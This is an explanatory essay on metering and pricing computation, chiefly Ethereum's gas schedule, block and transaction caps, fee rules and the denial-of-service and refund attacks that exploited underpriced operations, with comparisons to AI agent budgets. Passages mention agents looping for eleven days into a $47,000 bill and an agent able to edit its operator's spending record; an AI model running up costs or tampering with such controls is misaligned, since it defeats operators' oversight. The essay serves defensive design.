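# Metering and pricing computation to bound what autonomous agents can consume

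## Why untrusted programs and agents need a meter

Resource metering means counting what a program uses while it runs, assigning each use a price, and stopping the program once it has spent its allowance. Operators of shared computers need it when they run code they did not write and cannot vet. A faulty or hostile program can tie up someone else's processor, fill their storage or run up their bill. How much harm it can do, and to whom, depends on the host.

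A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers (nodes) maintain together. Ethereum also stores small programs, known as smart contracts, on its ledger, and anyone can send a transaction that runs one. Vitalik Buterin explained in the 2014 Ethereum white paper that every node that downloads and validates a block, now or in the future, executes the code that the block's transactions trigger. One endless loop would therefore hang the whole network. The nodes must also agree on the result, so they have to count steps instead of using an ordinary timer, which would cut the same program off at different points on fast and slow machines.

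WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. A runtime executes the compiled code in a sandbox that lets the code access only its own memory and reach the outside world only through host functions the operator supplies. But a loop that stays within these limits can still occupy a processor forever, so some runtimes also give the code an allowance, called fuel, and deduct from it as the code runs.

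An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it (such as a web search or a script), appends the result and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer or something else ends the loop. The agent may also start subagents, each with its own loop. Providers bill for every token the model reads or writes, and tools may carry additional fees. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that token use is partly random and that the operator sees it only afterward. An operator therefore can't calculate the exact cost of a model call in advance, the way a blockchain node can for an opcode.

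### Why inspection cannot replace an allowance

No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, so checking programs before running them can't replace a meter. This is known as the halting problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry gives a short proof. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, already described the result as well-known folklore among programmers.

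Suppose someone had written a checker H that takes the text of any program P and any input w, and always reports correctly whether P halts on w. A programmer could then write a second program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts on its own text, and then does the opposite: D loops forever if H reports that P halts, and stops at once if H reports that P does not. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have reported that D does not halt. If D loops, H must have reported that D halts. H is wrong either way, so no such checker exists. (Alan Turing's paper of 1936 treated a neighboring problem. His machines printed the digits of real numbers and were supposed to run forever, so he asked whether a given machine would go on printing.)

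Despite the theorem, many particular programs can be proved to halt, and a cautious host could accept only those. Bitcoin's designers did roughly this by leaving loops out of its scripting language, which made some scripts less convenient to write. Buterin estimated that a script for a different signature algorithm would need 256 rounds of multiplication, each written out separately.

The more serious problem is that a program guaranteed to stop may still run for a very long time. Buterin gives the example of a chain of 51 contracts with no loops. Contract C0 calls C1 twice, C1 calls C2 twice, and so on down to C49, which calls C50 twice. C50 performs one step of work, so a single transaction sent to C0 triggers 2^50 steps, about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take thirteen days at a billion steps a second. Buterin considered having nodes detect this beforehand by storing a worst-case step count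 for each contract and adding up the counts through the calls. But the nodes would have to forbid contracts that create other contracts, and a contract may not determine which address it calls until it runs. He concluded that a language without loops needs the same controls as a language with them.

This example is arguably a stronger reason for a host to set an allowance than the halting theorem is. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for whether programs halt, but even a perfect checker would have approved the chain of 51 contracts, because the chain does eventually halt.

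A host can give a program an allowance of computational steps and stop it if it is still running when the allowance runs out. No general method can determine whether every program will eventually stop, but the host can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many.

Stopping a program midway can leave its work half done. Buterin describes a contract that pays out a withdrawal and then sets the customer's balance to zero. An attacker could supply enough gas for the payment but not for the reset. Ethereum therefore undoes every change made by an execution that runs out of gas, but keeps the fee. This works because the nodes control everything the contract can alter. The operator of an AI agent lacks that control and cannot, for example, recall an email the agent sent before it was halted.

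### Meter, schedule and budget

The word "metering" often covers three separate jobs. If a program performs 400 additions and reads a disk twice, the meter records those counts. A schedule assigns a number of units to each kind of operation, say 1 for an addition and 50 for a disk read. The total is then 500 units. The budget is the most units the program may use. If the budget is 450 units, the host stops the program before it finishes.

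Keeping the jobs separate matters because each can fail on its own. If the meter misses disk reads, the program appears to have used 400 units and finishes within its budget. If the meter counts correctly but the schedule sets a disk read at 1 unit, the total is 402 and the program still finishes within its budget. Even with a correct count and correct rates, the program has no limit if nobody has set a budget.

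On Ethereum, the gas price is the money a sender pays per unit of gas. It changes the sender's bill but not the amount of work the gas covers, so a transaction with a given gas budget runs out at the same step whatever the gas price.

### A price and a cap

If users pay for what they consume, why limit consumption as well? Buterin set out the best case for relying on price alone. Imagine N miners (the nodes that then assembled Ethereum's blocks and collected the fees), all with equal computing power. A transaction has k operations, its sender offers a fee of R per operation, and each operation costs every node C to process. A miner has a 1/N chance of collecting the fee, so the expected reward is kR/N, while the cost of processing is kC. The miner will include the transaction only if

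kR/N > kC, or equivalently R > NC.

NC is what the operation costs the entire network, so selfish miners would admit only transactions that are worth more to their senders than they cost the network.

Buterin himself called the underlying assumption inaccurate. Mining power may be very unequal, and there are "speculators, political enemies and crazies" who want to harm the network and would pay fees to do so. His remedy was to cap the operations in a block at a set multiple of their long-run average, regardless of the fees offered.

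A price deters only people who mind paying. Attackers do not, and someone spending another person's money may not either. A program takes its costs into account only if someone has programmed it to. Ye and Tan describe an incident in which agents looped for eleven days before a $47,000 invoice alerted anyone. A cap would have stopped the loop whatever its cause.

But a cap that stops a worthless loop will also stop a valuable computation, even one step before its answer. Capping each program doesn't limit total computation either if one person can submit any number of programs, which is why Ethereum caps each block as well as each transaction. Even with caps, prices help decide whose programs run within the limit.

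### Two early designs

These ideas are older than blockchains. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, observed that a computer system can make its rules genuine constraints, while a legal system can only penalize violations. They proposed software in which machine owners charge programs for processor time and storage, programs pass the charges on to whomever they serve, and the ultimate user pays for everything. In a companion essay, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out an auction for processor time. A simple auction fails because a program waiting for the processor cannot run to raise its bid. In their version, each bid rises automatically at a rate fixed when the program joins. A bid that starts from zero at time t₀ equals rate × (t − t₀) at time t. Because the bid keeps rising, a program whose user can pay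 will eventually get its turn.

General Magic, a software company, put limits of this kind into a commercial product, Telescript, in the 1990s. Telescript was a language for mobile agents, programs that moved between computers on a network while running, for instance to buy theater tickets. White's *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996) explains that each agent had permits that could limit its lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its total computation. The agent's owner, the network region and the place it was visiting could each set a permit, and the strictest limit applied. The system destroyed any agent that exceeded it. An agent could also set itself a tighter temporary permit, and exceeding that one led only to a notification. White's sample shopping agent uses such a permit to limit itself to 90 percent of its time and computation, leaving the rest for its return home. According to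 General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), the main purpose of permits was to prevent the consumption of resources "in unintended amounts", for the benefit of both the users who pay and the providers.

Both sources are limited as evidence. Miller and Drexler were making a proposal, and they acknowledged that no existing language for open systems offered the resource accounting it required. General Magic's documents specify what permits do but don't record how well they held up against determined attackers.

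### Four tests for a metered system

To bound what a program can consume, a meter must charge for every use, and the charge must track the resources each use consumes. The budget must also cover everything the program starts, and the program must not be able to tamper with the meter.

Drexler and Miller argued that programs must pay for every resource they use, because free resources in an evolving system lead to parasitism. Their example is a ring of data spread across several companies' machines, in which each piece refers to the next and nobody uses any of it. Each company keeps its piece because another piece still refers to it. If storage carries rent, the ring loses its space because it has no income to pay with. Telescript's separate limits on lifetime and size met a similar need, because an agent that only waits takes up memory while computing almost nothing.

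Charging for every operation limits what a program can consume only if the rates are accurate. If an operation is priced at 1 unit but takes as much machine time as 100 units of ordinary work, a program built only from that operation can use 100 times the machine time its budget was meant to allow. Perez and Livshits (2019) replayed two and a half months of Ethereum contract executions in *Broken Metre* and found that gas was only marginally correlated with processor and memory use. A fixed price table stays wrong until somebody edits it, whereas an auction like Drexler and Miller's would adjust its prices as demand changed.

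A limit on each program doesn't limit their total use if programs can start other programs. Miller and Drexler pointed to the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn. Two programs that share a machine get half each, but if one starts eight copies of itself, it gets nine turns in ten without any process exceeding its share. Making the copies draw on the original's allowance prevents this. Ethereum works this way. In Buterin's example, a contract that receives 1,000 gas, uses 600 and calls another contract that uses 300 has 100 left. In Telescript, the engine (the program that ran the agents) deducted a new agent's finite computation allowance from its creator's, and the allowance could not exceed what the creator had left. A new agent's lifetime limit could also be no longer than its creator's, but General Magic counted it from the new agent's construction, so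 a line of descendants could outlive the first agent for as long as the computation allowance lasted. Ye and Tan want the stricter of these two rules, budget conservation, for AI agents that delegate.

A Telescript agent could read its permit but could not raise its own limits, which the engine enforced. Miller and Drexler explain that security depends on what programs cannot do, and that adding a well-behaved interpreter on top of an insecure system does not restrict code that runs beside the interpreter. Such code can ignore the interpreter's rules and tamper with the programs inside it. An AI agent that can edit the file where its operator records spending is in much the same position. A spending limit written into an agent's prompt is an instruction to the model, and no meter enforces it.

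## How Ethereum charges gas for each operation

Every Ethereum transaction has a gas limit, which is the most gas its sender will let it use, and a maximum gas price the sender will accept. Under the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Specification*, which gives the network's rules as program code, a node first checks that the sender can pay for the whole limit at that maximum price, plus any money the transaction transfers. A transaction that fails this check can't enter a block, and its sender pays nothing. If the transaction passes, the node deducts the gas limit times the actual gas price from the sender's account before any code runs. This reserves the most the execution may cost, so the money is certain to be available at the end.

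The node then subtracts a base charge of 21,000 from the gas limit and leaves the rest for the code to use. The EVM runs the code one opcode at a time and deducts each opcode's charge from the remaining gas, usually before executing it. An endless loop therefore stops when the gas runs out. The shortest possible loop has three opcodes: one marks the place to jump to (1 gas), one supplies that place's position (2 gas) and one jumps (8 gas). Each round uses 11 gas, so the highest gas limit Ethereum allows for a transaction runs out after about 1.5 million rounds.

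If the code finishes, settlement follows. The node returns the money for the unused gas.

If the next opcode requires more gas than remains, execution fails. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Interpreter*, the node then sets the remaining gas to zero and restores the state from a snapshot it took before the code started. The sender pays for the entire gas limit and gets no result. The failed transaction stays in the block and still uses up its serial number, so nobody can submit it again.

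### Why failed work costs money

Ethereum charges for the gas a transaction uses even if it later undoes the transaction. If it returned the fee, an attacker could submit code that computes until its gas is nearly gone and then fails on purpose. The attacker could make every node do this work repeatedly for free, because nodes can't reliably identify such code in advance.

A contract can also stop deliberately, for instance because a buyer has sent too little money. It does this with the REVERT opcode, which undoes the changes but leaves the unused gas with the sender. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Exceptions*, most other failures have the same effect as running out of gas. If a transaction with a limit of a million gas hits an invalid opcode at its first step, the sender pays for the full million, which is more than is needed to cover the nodes' costs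 because they did almost no work.

### The main charges

Ethereum's developers are testing an upgrade, Glamsterdam, that will change part of the gas schedule. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* that it would reach a test network in mid-December, so the main network still used the older values in early December 2026. The Ethereum Foundation lists these values in *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*.

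Arithmetic costs little gas: 3 for an addition and 5 for a multiplication or division. Operations that take more work on larger inputs also cost more gas as the input grows. For example, computing a hash (a short fingerprint of some data) costs 30 gas plus 6 for every 32 bytes.

Reading the state costs far more, because a node may have to fetch the value from a database on disk. A contract keeps its data in numbered storage slots of 32 bytes each. The first time a transaction reads a slot, the slot is "cold" and the read costs 2,100 gas. After that the slot is "warm", and each further read in the same transaction costs 100. Reading another account's data, such as its balance, costs 2,600 gas the first time and 100 after that.

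The EVM keeps a list of what each transaction has touched and starts a new list for the next one. The charge depends only on this list, because nodes' caches differ and all nodes have to arrive at the same total. If one transaction reads a slot and the next reads it again, the second is also charged 2,100 gas, even if a node still has the slot in memory. Senders can declare slots in advance, for 1,900 gas per slot and 2,400 for the account that holds them, which makes those slots warm from the start.

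The price of a write depends on what it changes. Ethereum's code for the storage instructions compares the slot's value at the start of the transaction, its current value and the new value, which leads to these charges:

| Write | Cold slot | Warm slot |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a slot that was empty | 22,100 | 20,000 |
| Change a value that was not zero | 5,000 | 2,900 |
| Write the value the slot already holds | 2,200 | 100 |
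| Change the slot again in the same transaction | (always warm) | 100 |

A node must read a storage slot before it can price a write to it, so it does some work before charging. But the write fails immediately, before the read, unless more than 2,300 gas remains, which is enough to pay for the read. If the remaining gas doesn't cover the full price, the write fails and forfeits that gas, so the read is still paid for.

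A program that sets a used slot to zero earns a refund of 4,800 gas. Total refunds can't exceed one fifth of the gas used. The node applies them only at settlement, so the sender's limit must cover the full cost first. Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025) explain in *EIP-8038* that a program loses the refund if it fills the slot again in the same transaction. Otherwise it could profit by emptying and refilling one slot.

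A program pays once to write a value to storage, but full nodes keep the value until someone clears it. Drexler and Miller wanted to charge rent for storage for this reason. Ethereum charges no rent, so 22,100 gas buys space on every full node indefinitely, and the refund for clearing the value is only a weak incentive to do so.

### A small transaction, added up

For example, a contract might keep a counter, initially nonzero, in slot 0. When a transaction with no input data calls the contract, it reads the counter, adds 1 and stores the result.

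| Step | Gas |
|---|---|
| Base charge | 21,000 |
| Supply the slot number | 2 |
| Read the slot (cold) | 2,100 |
| Supply the number 1 | 3 |
| Add | 3 |
| Supply the slot number again | 2 |
| Write the new value (warm slot, already in use) | 2,900 |
| **Total** | **26,010** |

The read and the write account for 5,000 of the 5,010 gas that the code itself uses. If the contract stored the result in a different, empty slot, the write would use 22,100 gas and the total would rise to 45,211.

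Say the sender sets a limit of 30,000 gas and the gas price is 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency). The node reserves 300,000 gwei, charges 260,100 and returns 39,900. With a limit of 25,000, the contract would reach the write with 1,890 gas left, too little to complete it, and fail. The counter would keep its old value, and the sender would pay 250,000 gwei, almost as much as for the successful run.

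### Memory

Besides storage, a running program has memory, a scratch space that disappears when the program ends. The total charge for a words of 32 bytes is

C(a) = 3a + ⌊a²/512⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 words (32 kilobytes) this gives 3,000 + 1,953 = 4,953 gas. For 10,000 words it gives 30,000 + 195,312 = 225,312 gas, about 45 times as much for ten times the memory. A program that already has 1,000 words and grows to 10,000 pays the difference, 220,359 gas. The EVM counts from the beginning of memory to the furthest word the program has touched, so touching only the 10,000th word costs as much as using all of them.

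The squared term in Ethereum's memory charge rounds down to zero for the first 22 words, as qbzzt explained in *Understanding the Yellow Paper's EVM Specifications* (2022), so small programs pay a flat 3 gas per word. According to Cooper and Zhou in *EIP-7923* (2025), the squared term is meant to stop attackers from exhausting nodes' memory. A transaction that spent the most gas Ethereum permits entirely on memory could obtain only about 2.9 megabytes in a single call frame.

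The formula also restarts from zero in each call frame. Ethereum charges a total of 127,656 gas for two frames with 5,000 words each, excluding the gas for the call, although they occupy as much memory as one frame with 10,000 words. Cooper and Zhou proposed a charge proportional to the memory in use, but developers declined to include it in Glamsterdam.

### Caps on blocks and transactions

A sender chooses a transaction's gas limit, but two caps apply no matter how much the sender is willing to pay. The older cap, the block gas limit, restricts the total gas of all transactions in a block. It was 60 million in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026), and developers were considering up to 200 million. Validators, the nodes that now propose blocks, can change the limit by less than 1/1024 from one block to the next,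 so doubling it would take more than 700 consecutive blocks.

A transaction can enter a block only if its whole gas limit fits into the gas the block has left. After the transaction runs, the block counts only the gas it used, minus refunds. Since refunds can reach a fifth of the gas used, nodes may execute up to a quarter more gas than the block's total shows, or close to 75 million in a block of 60 million. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists a proposal to stop subtracting refunds from the block's total.

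Until December 2025, a single transaction could fill an entire block. In *EIP-7825*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) argued that such transactions load the network unevenly, can enlarge the state considerably and take long to verify. They proposed capping each transaction at 16,777,216 (2²⁴) gas. The cap took effect on the main network on December 3, 2025, with the upgrade described in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.osaka*. It applies to the gas limit the sender sets, even if the code would use much less. Nodes reject a transaction with a higher limit, and any block that contains one is invalid.

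At a block limit of 60 million gas, three transactions of the maximum size fit into a block, with about 9.7 million gas to spare. A cap also helps nodes that process several transactions in parallel, because one very large transaction would delay the others. *Capping Transaction Gas*, an analysis of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would affect mainly a small number of sophisticated users and applications. No user would have paid more than 0.27 ether extra over the period. Affected users must split their work into several transactions, however, and lose the guarantee that either all of it happens or none of it does, because the first transaction's changes remain even if the second fails.

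### How the gas price follows demand

Under EIP-1559, the gas price has two parts. The base fee is the same for every transaction in a block, and the network destroys it. The priority fee is a tip to the validator that proposed the block. If the base fee exceeds the most a sender will pay, the transaction must wait.

The base fee depends on how full the previous block was. The target is half the block gas limit, 30 million at present. If the previous block used U gas and the target is T, then, apart from rounding,

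new base fee = old base fee × (1 + (U − T) / 8T).

A full block raises the base fee by 12.5 percent, an empty one lowers it by 12.5 percent, and a block exactly on target leaves it unchanged. The *EIP 1559 FAQ* describes the purpose as letting some of the short-term swings in demand change block sizes instead of fees. The rule also makes it expensive to flood the network for long, because ten full blocks in a row more than triple the base fee and a hundred would multiply it by about 130,000.

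The base fee can't correct an error in the gas schedule, because it multiplies the gas cost of every opcode by the same number. If an operation uses a tenth as much gas as additions that take the same machine time, it stays underpriced tenfold relative to addition, whether gas costs 1 gwei or 100.

The base fee wouldn't react to the extra load either, because it depends on gas used and not on how long nodes work. A block with 30 million gas of the underpriced operation is exactly on target, so the fee stays the same even though nodes work ten times as long as they would on additions. Attackers have exploited such gaps, and Ethereum's developers responded by changing the gas schedule.

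Silva and Dietrichs report that the execution time per unit of gas still varies widely, even among opcodes that only compute. Some of this variation comes from overpriced opcodes, which are not dangerous. Silva and Dietrichs expect every computing opcode examined to be fast enough at its current price for the throughput developers want, once nodes can use the parallel processing planned for Glamsterdam. They still propose higher charges for much of the work that reads or changes the state.

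A market can adjust relative prices only between resources that have separate prices. Ethereum has one such resource, the blob, which is a large package of data that a transaction can carry. Blobs have their own gas and price, with a target of 14 blobs per block and a maximum of 21. When demand for blobs rises, they can become more expensive relative to computation without any change to the gas schedule.

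## How attackers exploited operations priced too low

### The attacks of 2016

On September 22, 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that did little except repeatedly look up the size of other contracts' code. The opcode for this, EXTCODESIZE, cost 20 gas, less than seven additions. But a node often had to fetch the contract from disk first, and the contracts were about 18 kilobytes long. In *Transaction spam attack*, Buterin (2016) counted about 50,000 disk fetches per block and reported that blocks took as long as 20 to 60 seconds to validate. At 20 gas each, those fetches cost about a million gas, under a quarter of the block gas limit at the time.

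During the attack, the network produced blocks at a third to a half of its usual rate. The nodes stayed in agreement, and none of the clients (the software that runs a node) stopped entirely. The malicious transactions took 20 to 80 seconds to execute when Perez and Livshits later replayed them, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. An attacker could buy about 1,500 of the reads for less than a cent.

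Buterin's first remedy, which left the gas schedule unchanged, was to ask node operators to enlarge their caches, so that fewer reads would reach the disk, and to ask miners to vote the block gas limit down by about two thirds, to 1.5 million. The lower limit cut the longest possible block processing time by the same proportion, but it also left less space for ordinary users' transactions. Developers also prepared a change to the mining software that would halve a miner's target for the limit whenever a block took more than five seconds to process. Each miner could time blocks with its own clock, because miners don't have to agree on how to vote.

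Shortly afterward, an attack targeted the state itself. The SUICIDE opcode, since renamed SELFDESTRUCT, deletes a contract and sends its remaining ether to an address of the contract's choice. If no account existed at that address, the EVM created one. SUICIDE cost no gas, so an attacker could create and destroy a contract within one transaction and leave a new, empty account behind each time for a tiny fee. Perez and Livshits report that this overloaded the nodes' memory, particularly in Geth, the client written in Go. Unlike slow reads, which do harm only while the attacker keeps sending them, the empty accounts stayed on every full node after the attack stopped.

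By October 13 users were struggling to get transactions into blocks. *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) recommended that miners lower the gas limit again, to 500,000, which is enough for 23 plain transfers of ether per block.

The lasting fix required a hard fork, an upgrade that changes the network's rules and that every node must install. EIP-150 took effect later in October, after Ethereum's developers postponed it by 6,000 blocks for more testing. It raised EXTCODESIZE from 20 gas to 700 and SLOAD, the opcode that reads a storage slot, from 50 to 200. SUICIDE went from 0 to 5,000, plus the usual charge for a new account if it created one. At 700 gas each, 50,000 size lookups would have used 35 million gas, several times a block's limit.

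Higher prices did not remove the accounts that already existed. A second hard fork, in November, let nodes remove accounts that had no code, no balance, no stored values and a transaction count of zero.

### A systematic search for slow programs

EIP-150 corrected the pricing errors that attackers had found. Perez and Livshits wanted to know how many remained. They modified Aleth, a C++ client, to time each instruction and record memory use, then replayed about 416,000 blocks from early 2018. Their machine had four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, which people then considered enough for a full node.

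Even basic arithmetic was priced inconsistently. Division cost the same gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Exponentiation cost on average ten times as much gas as division but ran 40 percent faster.

To see what EIP-150 had changed, Perez and Livshits also compared 100,000 blocks from before it with 100,000 from after, and calculated the correlation between each transaction's gas and its use of each resource, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The coefficient rose from 0.775 to 0.907 for newly filled storage and from 0.545 to 0.755 for memory, but slipped from 0.528 to 0.507 for processor time. They call processor time "completely uncorrelated" with gas, which is too strong for a coefficient of about 0.5, and the 0.755 for memory is not weak either. The repricing made gas a better measure of storage but not of time, so a program that avoided filling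 storage might be both cheap and slow.

State reads were the hardest operations to price because the time they take depends on where the data is, so no fixed amount of gas can match both fast and slow reads. For EXTCODESIZE, the standard deviation of the measured times was larger than their mean. In a separate test, large generated contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system had the data cached in memory than when it had to read from disk. After 16 full blocks of other work, almost nothing useful remained in the cache.

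Perez and Livshits then used a genetic algorithm to search for programs that used as little gas per second as possible. It started with random but valid programs, weighted toward slow instructions, and measured how much gas each used per second. Over more than 200 generations, it combined parts of programs and swapped individual instructions to lower that rate. Ordinary contracts on the same machine used about 20 million gas per second, while the search found programs that used only about 100,000. Its slowest block, with 9.9 million gas, took about 93 seconds to run, though new blocks arrived about every 13 seconds.

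Perez and Livshits ran 10 million gas of such transactions, a full block at the time, on other clients as well:

| Client | Seconds | Gas per second |
|---|---|---|
| Aleth | 93.6 | 107,000 |
| Geth | 75.6 | 131,000 |
| Parity | 47.1 | 211,000 |
| Parity on a physical server | 18.2 | 543,000 |
| Geth with a fix | 3.3 | 3,021,000 |

Only the repaired version of Geth could have kept up. An attacker could have put an ordinary machine one block behind with about 2 million gas, less than a full block, for roughly 70 cents. This would have harmed people who ran nodes on modest hardware, but Perez and Livshits acknowledge that nobody knows what hardware most full nodes use.

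The security firm ChainSecurity reran the generated programs and found them less alarming. According to its *Disclosure* (2021), most of the blocks took only about a second on modern machines with large, already full caches. The search had also tuned the programs to one moment in the chain's history, so some of the slow lookups would no longer have been slow by the time an attacker used them. But ChainSecurity noticed that the search had been converging on a simple pattern, repeated lookups of account balances, which was much more dangerous than the programs themselves.

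### The state-lookup weakness

In early October 2019, two security researchers, Hubert Ritzdorf and Matthias Egli, worked with Perez to turn this observation into a practical attack and reported it to the Ethereum Foundation. The first version of *Broken Metre* had been public since September. The Foundation confirmed a $5,000 reward in November but kept the details of the attack private for another year and a half.

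The weakness lay in how clients stored the state. Swende and Szilagyi (2021), in *Dodging a bullet*, explain that the accounts are the leaves of a large tree. To find one, a node starts at the root and works down through eight or nine intermediate points, each of which requires a database lookup and possibly several disk operations. The positions are effectively random, which is the worst case for a database. Lookups also get slower over the years, because the tree becomes denser as people add accounts. An attacker could make matters worse by looking up accounts that didn't exist, since a node has to search all the way down the tree to confirm that an account is missing.

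ChainSecurity measured how long a standard cloud machine took to run 10 million gas of such lookups. Balance lookups, at 400 gas each, took 89 seconds in Parity and 76 in Geth. EXTCODESIZE, at 700 gas, took 50 seconds in Parity and 37 in Geth.

An already planned price rise, EIP-1884, took effect in December 2019 and raised balance lookups from 400 to 700 gas and SLOAD from 200 to 800. Measurements of EXTCODESIZE had already shown that this wouldn't be enough, because blocks could still take 50 seconds at 700 gas. Execution time falls only in inverse proportion to the price, so to get Parity down to five seconds by price alone, developers would have needed to charge about 7,000 gas for every lookup, including the harmless ones.

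Raising an operation's price can also break contracts that work only if a particular step stays within a fixed amount of gas. ChainSecurity found that EIP-1884 would break about 600 contracts belonging to organizations on the Aragon platform, as well as the popular exchange contract KyberSwap. Meanwhile, users and miners wanted a higher block gas limit, which would have allowed more lookups per block.

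Swende and Szilagyi describe how developers looked for a charge that would fall only on attackers. In February 2020 the developers proposed a penalty for each lookup of an account that didn't exist. But a node has to perform the lookup before it can tell whether the penalty applies, so it does the work even if the program has too little gas left to cover the penalty. Running out of gas also ends only the current call frame, so a contract further up could catch the failure and start again. Szilagyi calculated that this limited any effective penalty to about 800 gas, and the developers dropped the idea. Two other proposals, Oil and Karma, would have added a second counter, invisible to contracts, that could undo a whole transaction.

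They adopted a simpler design, EIP-2929, which introduced the separate prices for cold and warm accesses. An honest contract often returns to the same few slots, whereas the attack depended on touching a different account each time. Swende and Szilagyi put the increase in overall costs at less than one percent. A companion proposal, EIP-2930, let senders pay for accesses in advance so contracts with a tight gas allowance could keep working. Both took effect on April 15, 2021.

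The other half of the repair was ordinary engineering. Geth's developers added a snapshot, a second copy of the state in a flat format, where a node can find an account directly without working down the tree. It took an extra 25 gigabytes of disk space. Swende and Szilagyi tested 25 million gas of attack transactions with each repair:

| | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| Without snapshot | 14.3 s | 3.1 s |
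| With snapshot | 1.5 s | 0.3 s |

These tests ran on different machines from ChainSecurity's, so the times in seconds aren't comparable. The new prices made the attack about five times weaker, and the snapshot made it about ten times weaker. The snapshot, a software change, broke no contracts but protected only the nodes that installed it, while the gas schedule protects all nodes. Swende and Szilagyi estimated that an attacker could still make a Geth node without a snapshot spend 2.5 to 3 seconds on a block of 15 million gas, and that this would get worse as the state grew.

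They published the account in May 2021, when Geth nodes used snapshots by default. By then the weakness was an open secret among developers, and someone had disclosed it by mistake at least once.

The cost of the two main read operations has changed as follows since 2016. The last row gives the plans that Silva and Dietrichs list for the Glamsterdam upgrade. As of late November 2026, the upgrade had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

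| In force from | EXTCODESIZE | SLOAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2016 | 20 | 50 |
| October 2016 (EIP-150) | 700 | 200 |
| December 2019 (EIP-1884) | 700 | 800 |
| April 2021 (EIP-2929) | 2,600 cold, 100 warm | 2,100 cold, 100 warm |
| Glamsterdam (planned) | 3,000 cold, 100 warm, plus 100 for a second database lookup | 2,100 cold, 100 warm |

A cold EXTCODESIZE now costs 130 times what it did when the first attack began.

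### Refunds as a loophole

Ethereum has paid refunds since its launch to encourage developers to clear storage they no longer need. Buterin and Swende (2021) concluded in *EIP-3529* that the benefits had been far smaller than anticipated. Traders, however, had found the refunds useful.

Before 2021, filling an empty slot cost 20,000 gas. Clearing it later cost 5,000 and earned a refund of 15,000, for a net gain of 10,000. Because the refund was an amount of gas, its value in money rose with the gas price. A trader could fill slots with meaningless values while gas was cheap, then clear them as part of some other transaction when gas was expensive and so reduce that transaction's bill. Leaving aside overheads, this paid off if

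10,000 × later gas price > 20,000 × earlier gas price,

that is, whenever the gas price more than doubled. GasToken and similar contracts turned such slots into tokens that people could hold and trade. Morriss (2020), in *EIP-3300*, noted that refunds were especially valuable to their holders when the network was congested.

Storage was the underpriced resource. Ethereum charges no rent for it, so the trader paid nothing while full nodes kept the meaningless values. A rule meant to shrink the state had given people a reason to enlarge it.

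Refunds also weakened the block gas limit. A refund could cover up to half the gas a transaction used, and the block counted only what remained, so nodes might do almost twice the work the limit was meant to allow. This made other attacks worse. ChainSecurity calculated that refunds could have let a block with a limit of 10 million gas use about 20 million, with about 15 million of that available for slow lookups.

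EIP-3529, which took effect in August 2021, abolished the refund for SELFDESTRUCT and cut the others to their present limits. The refund for clearing a stored slot, now 4,800 gas, no longer exceeds the cost of accessing and clearing the slot, so the tokens lost their purpose. Glamsterdam would raise the refund to 11,616 gas, but this would still be just below the cost, because the write would rise to 10,000 gas on top of the 2,100 for a cold slot.

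The block limit still has a smaller version of the same flaw. *EIP-7778* (Adams and Wahrstätter, 2024) gives the example of a block that counted as 28.5 million gas after 4.01 million in refunds was subtracted. Nodes had executed 32.51 million, 2.51 million more than the limit then allowed.

Under EIP-7778, the sender would still receive the refund, but the block would count the gas before refunds. Discounts that reflect less work, such as the lower price of a warm read, would still reduce both the sender's bill and the block's count. Developers plan to include the change in the Glamsterdam upgrade. According to a newer draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the incentive to clean up "has not worked in practice", and charging more for creating state is the better remedy.

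### Rollups that charged for the wrong resource

Rollups are separate chains that execute transactions themselves and record them on Ethereum in batches, which makes each transaction much cheaper. A rollup pays for its own computation and for the space its data takes up on Ethereum, usually in blobs. Validity rollups must also produce a cryptographic proof that they executed each batch correctly. *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the fees on major rollups covered all of these costs, and found that each of them was open to at least one attack.

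An attacker could fill a rollup batch's data space with transactions that carried a lot of incompressible data and did almost no computation. These transactions would use little of the rollup's gas, so its gas price would hardly react. The data fee wouldn't react quickly either, because rollups tied it to the price of blobs on Ethereum, which was usually close to zero, rather than to congestion on the rollup.

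Chaliasos and colleagues calculated that crowding out other users in this way for half an hour would cost less than 2 ether on most rollups. On Linea, Optimism and Base, an attacker could have continued indefinitely for about 0.8 to 2.7 ether an hour, because the attack used too few blobs to push up their price on Ethereum. Other users could still have got through by paying more than the attacker, but they would have lost the low fees that are the main reason to use a rollup.

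Optimism's cap on data made it easier to attack. At times of high demand, it limited the data in each block, which also reduced the amount an attacker had to buy to fill one. A cap protects the network's machines, but it also makes it cheaper to shut out other users if the price doesn't rise as the capped space fills up. Arbitrum was harder to attack, partly because its gas price climbs steeply once use exceeds a target rate.

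The same transactions could also delay finality, the point at which Ethereum irrevocably confirms a batch. With 10 ether, an attacker could cause about 398 blocks (80 minutes) of disruption by filling Ethereum's blobs directly, or between 579 and 1,086 blocks by going through a rollup, depending on the rollup. On Scroll, which charged users a share of its fixed costs based on an expected batch size, the attack would have cost the operator an estimated $11,172 an hour.

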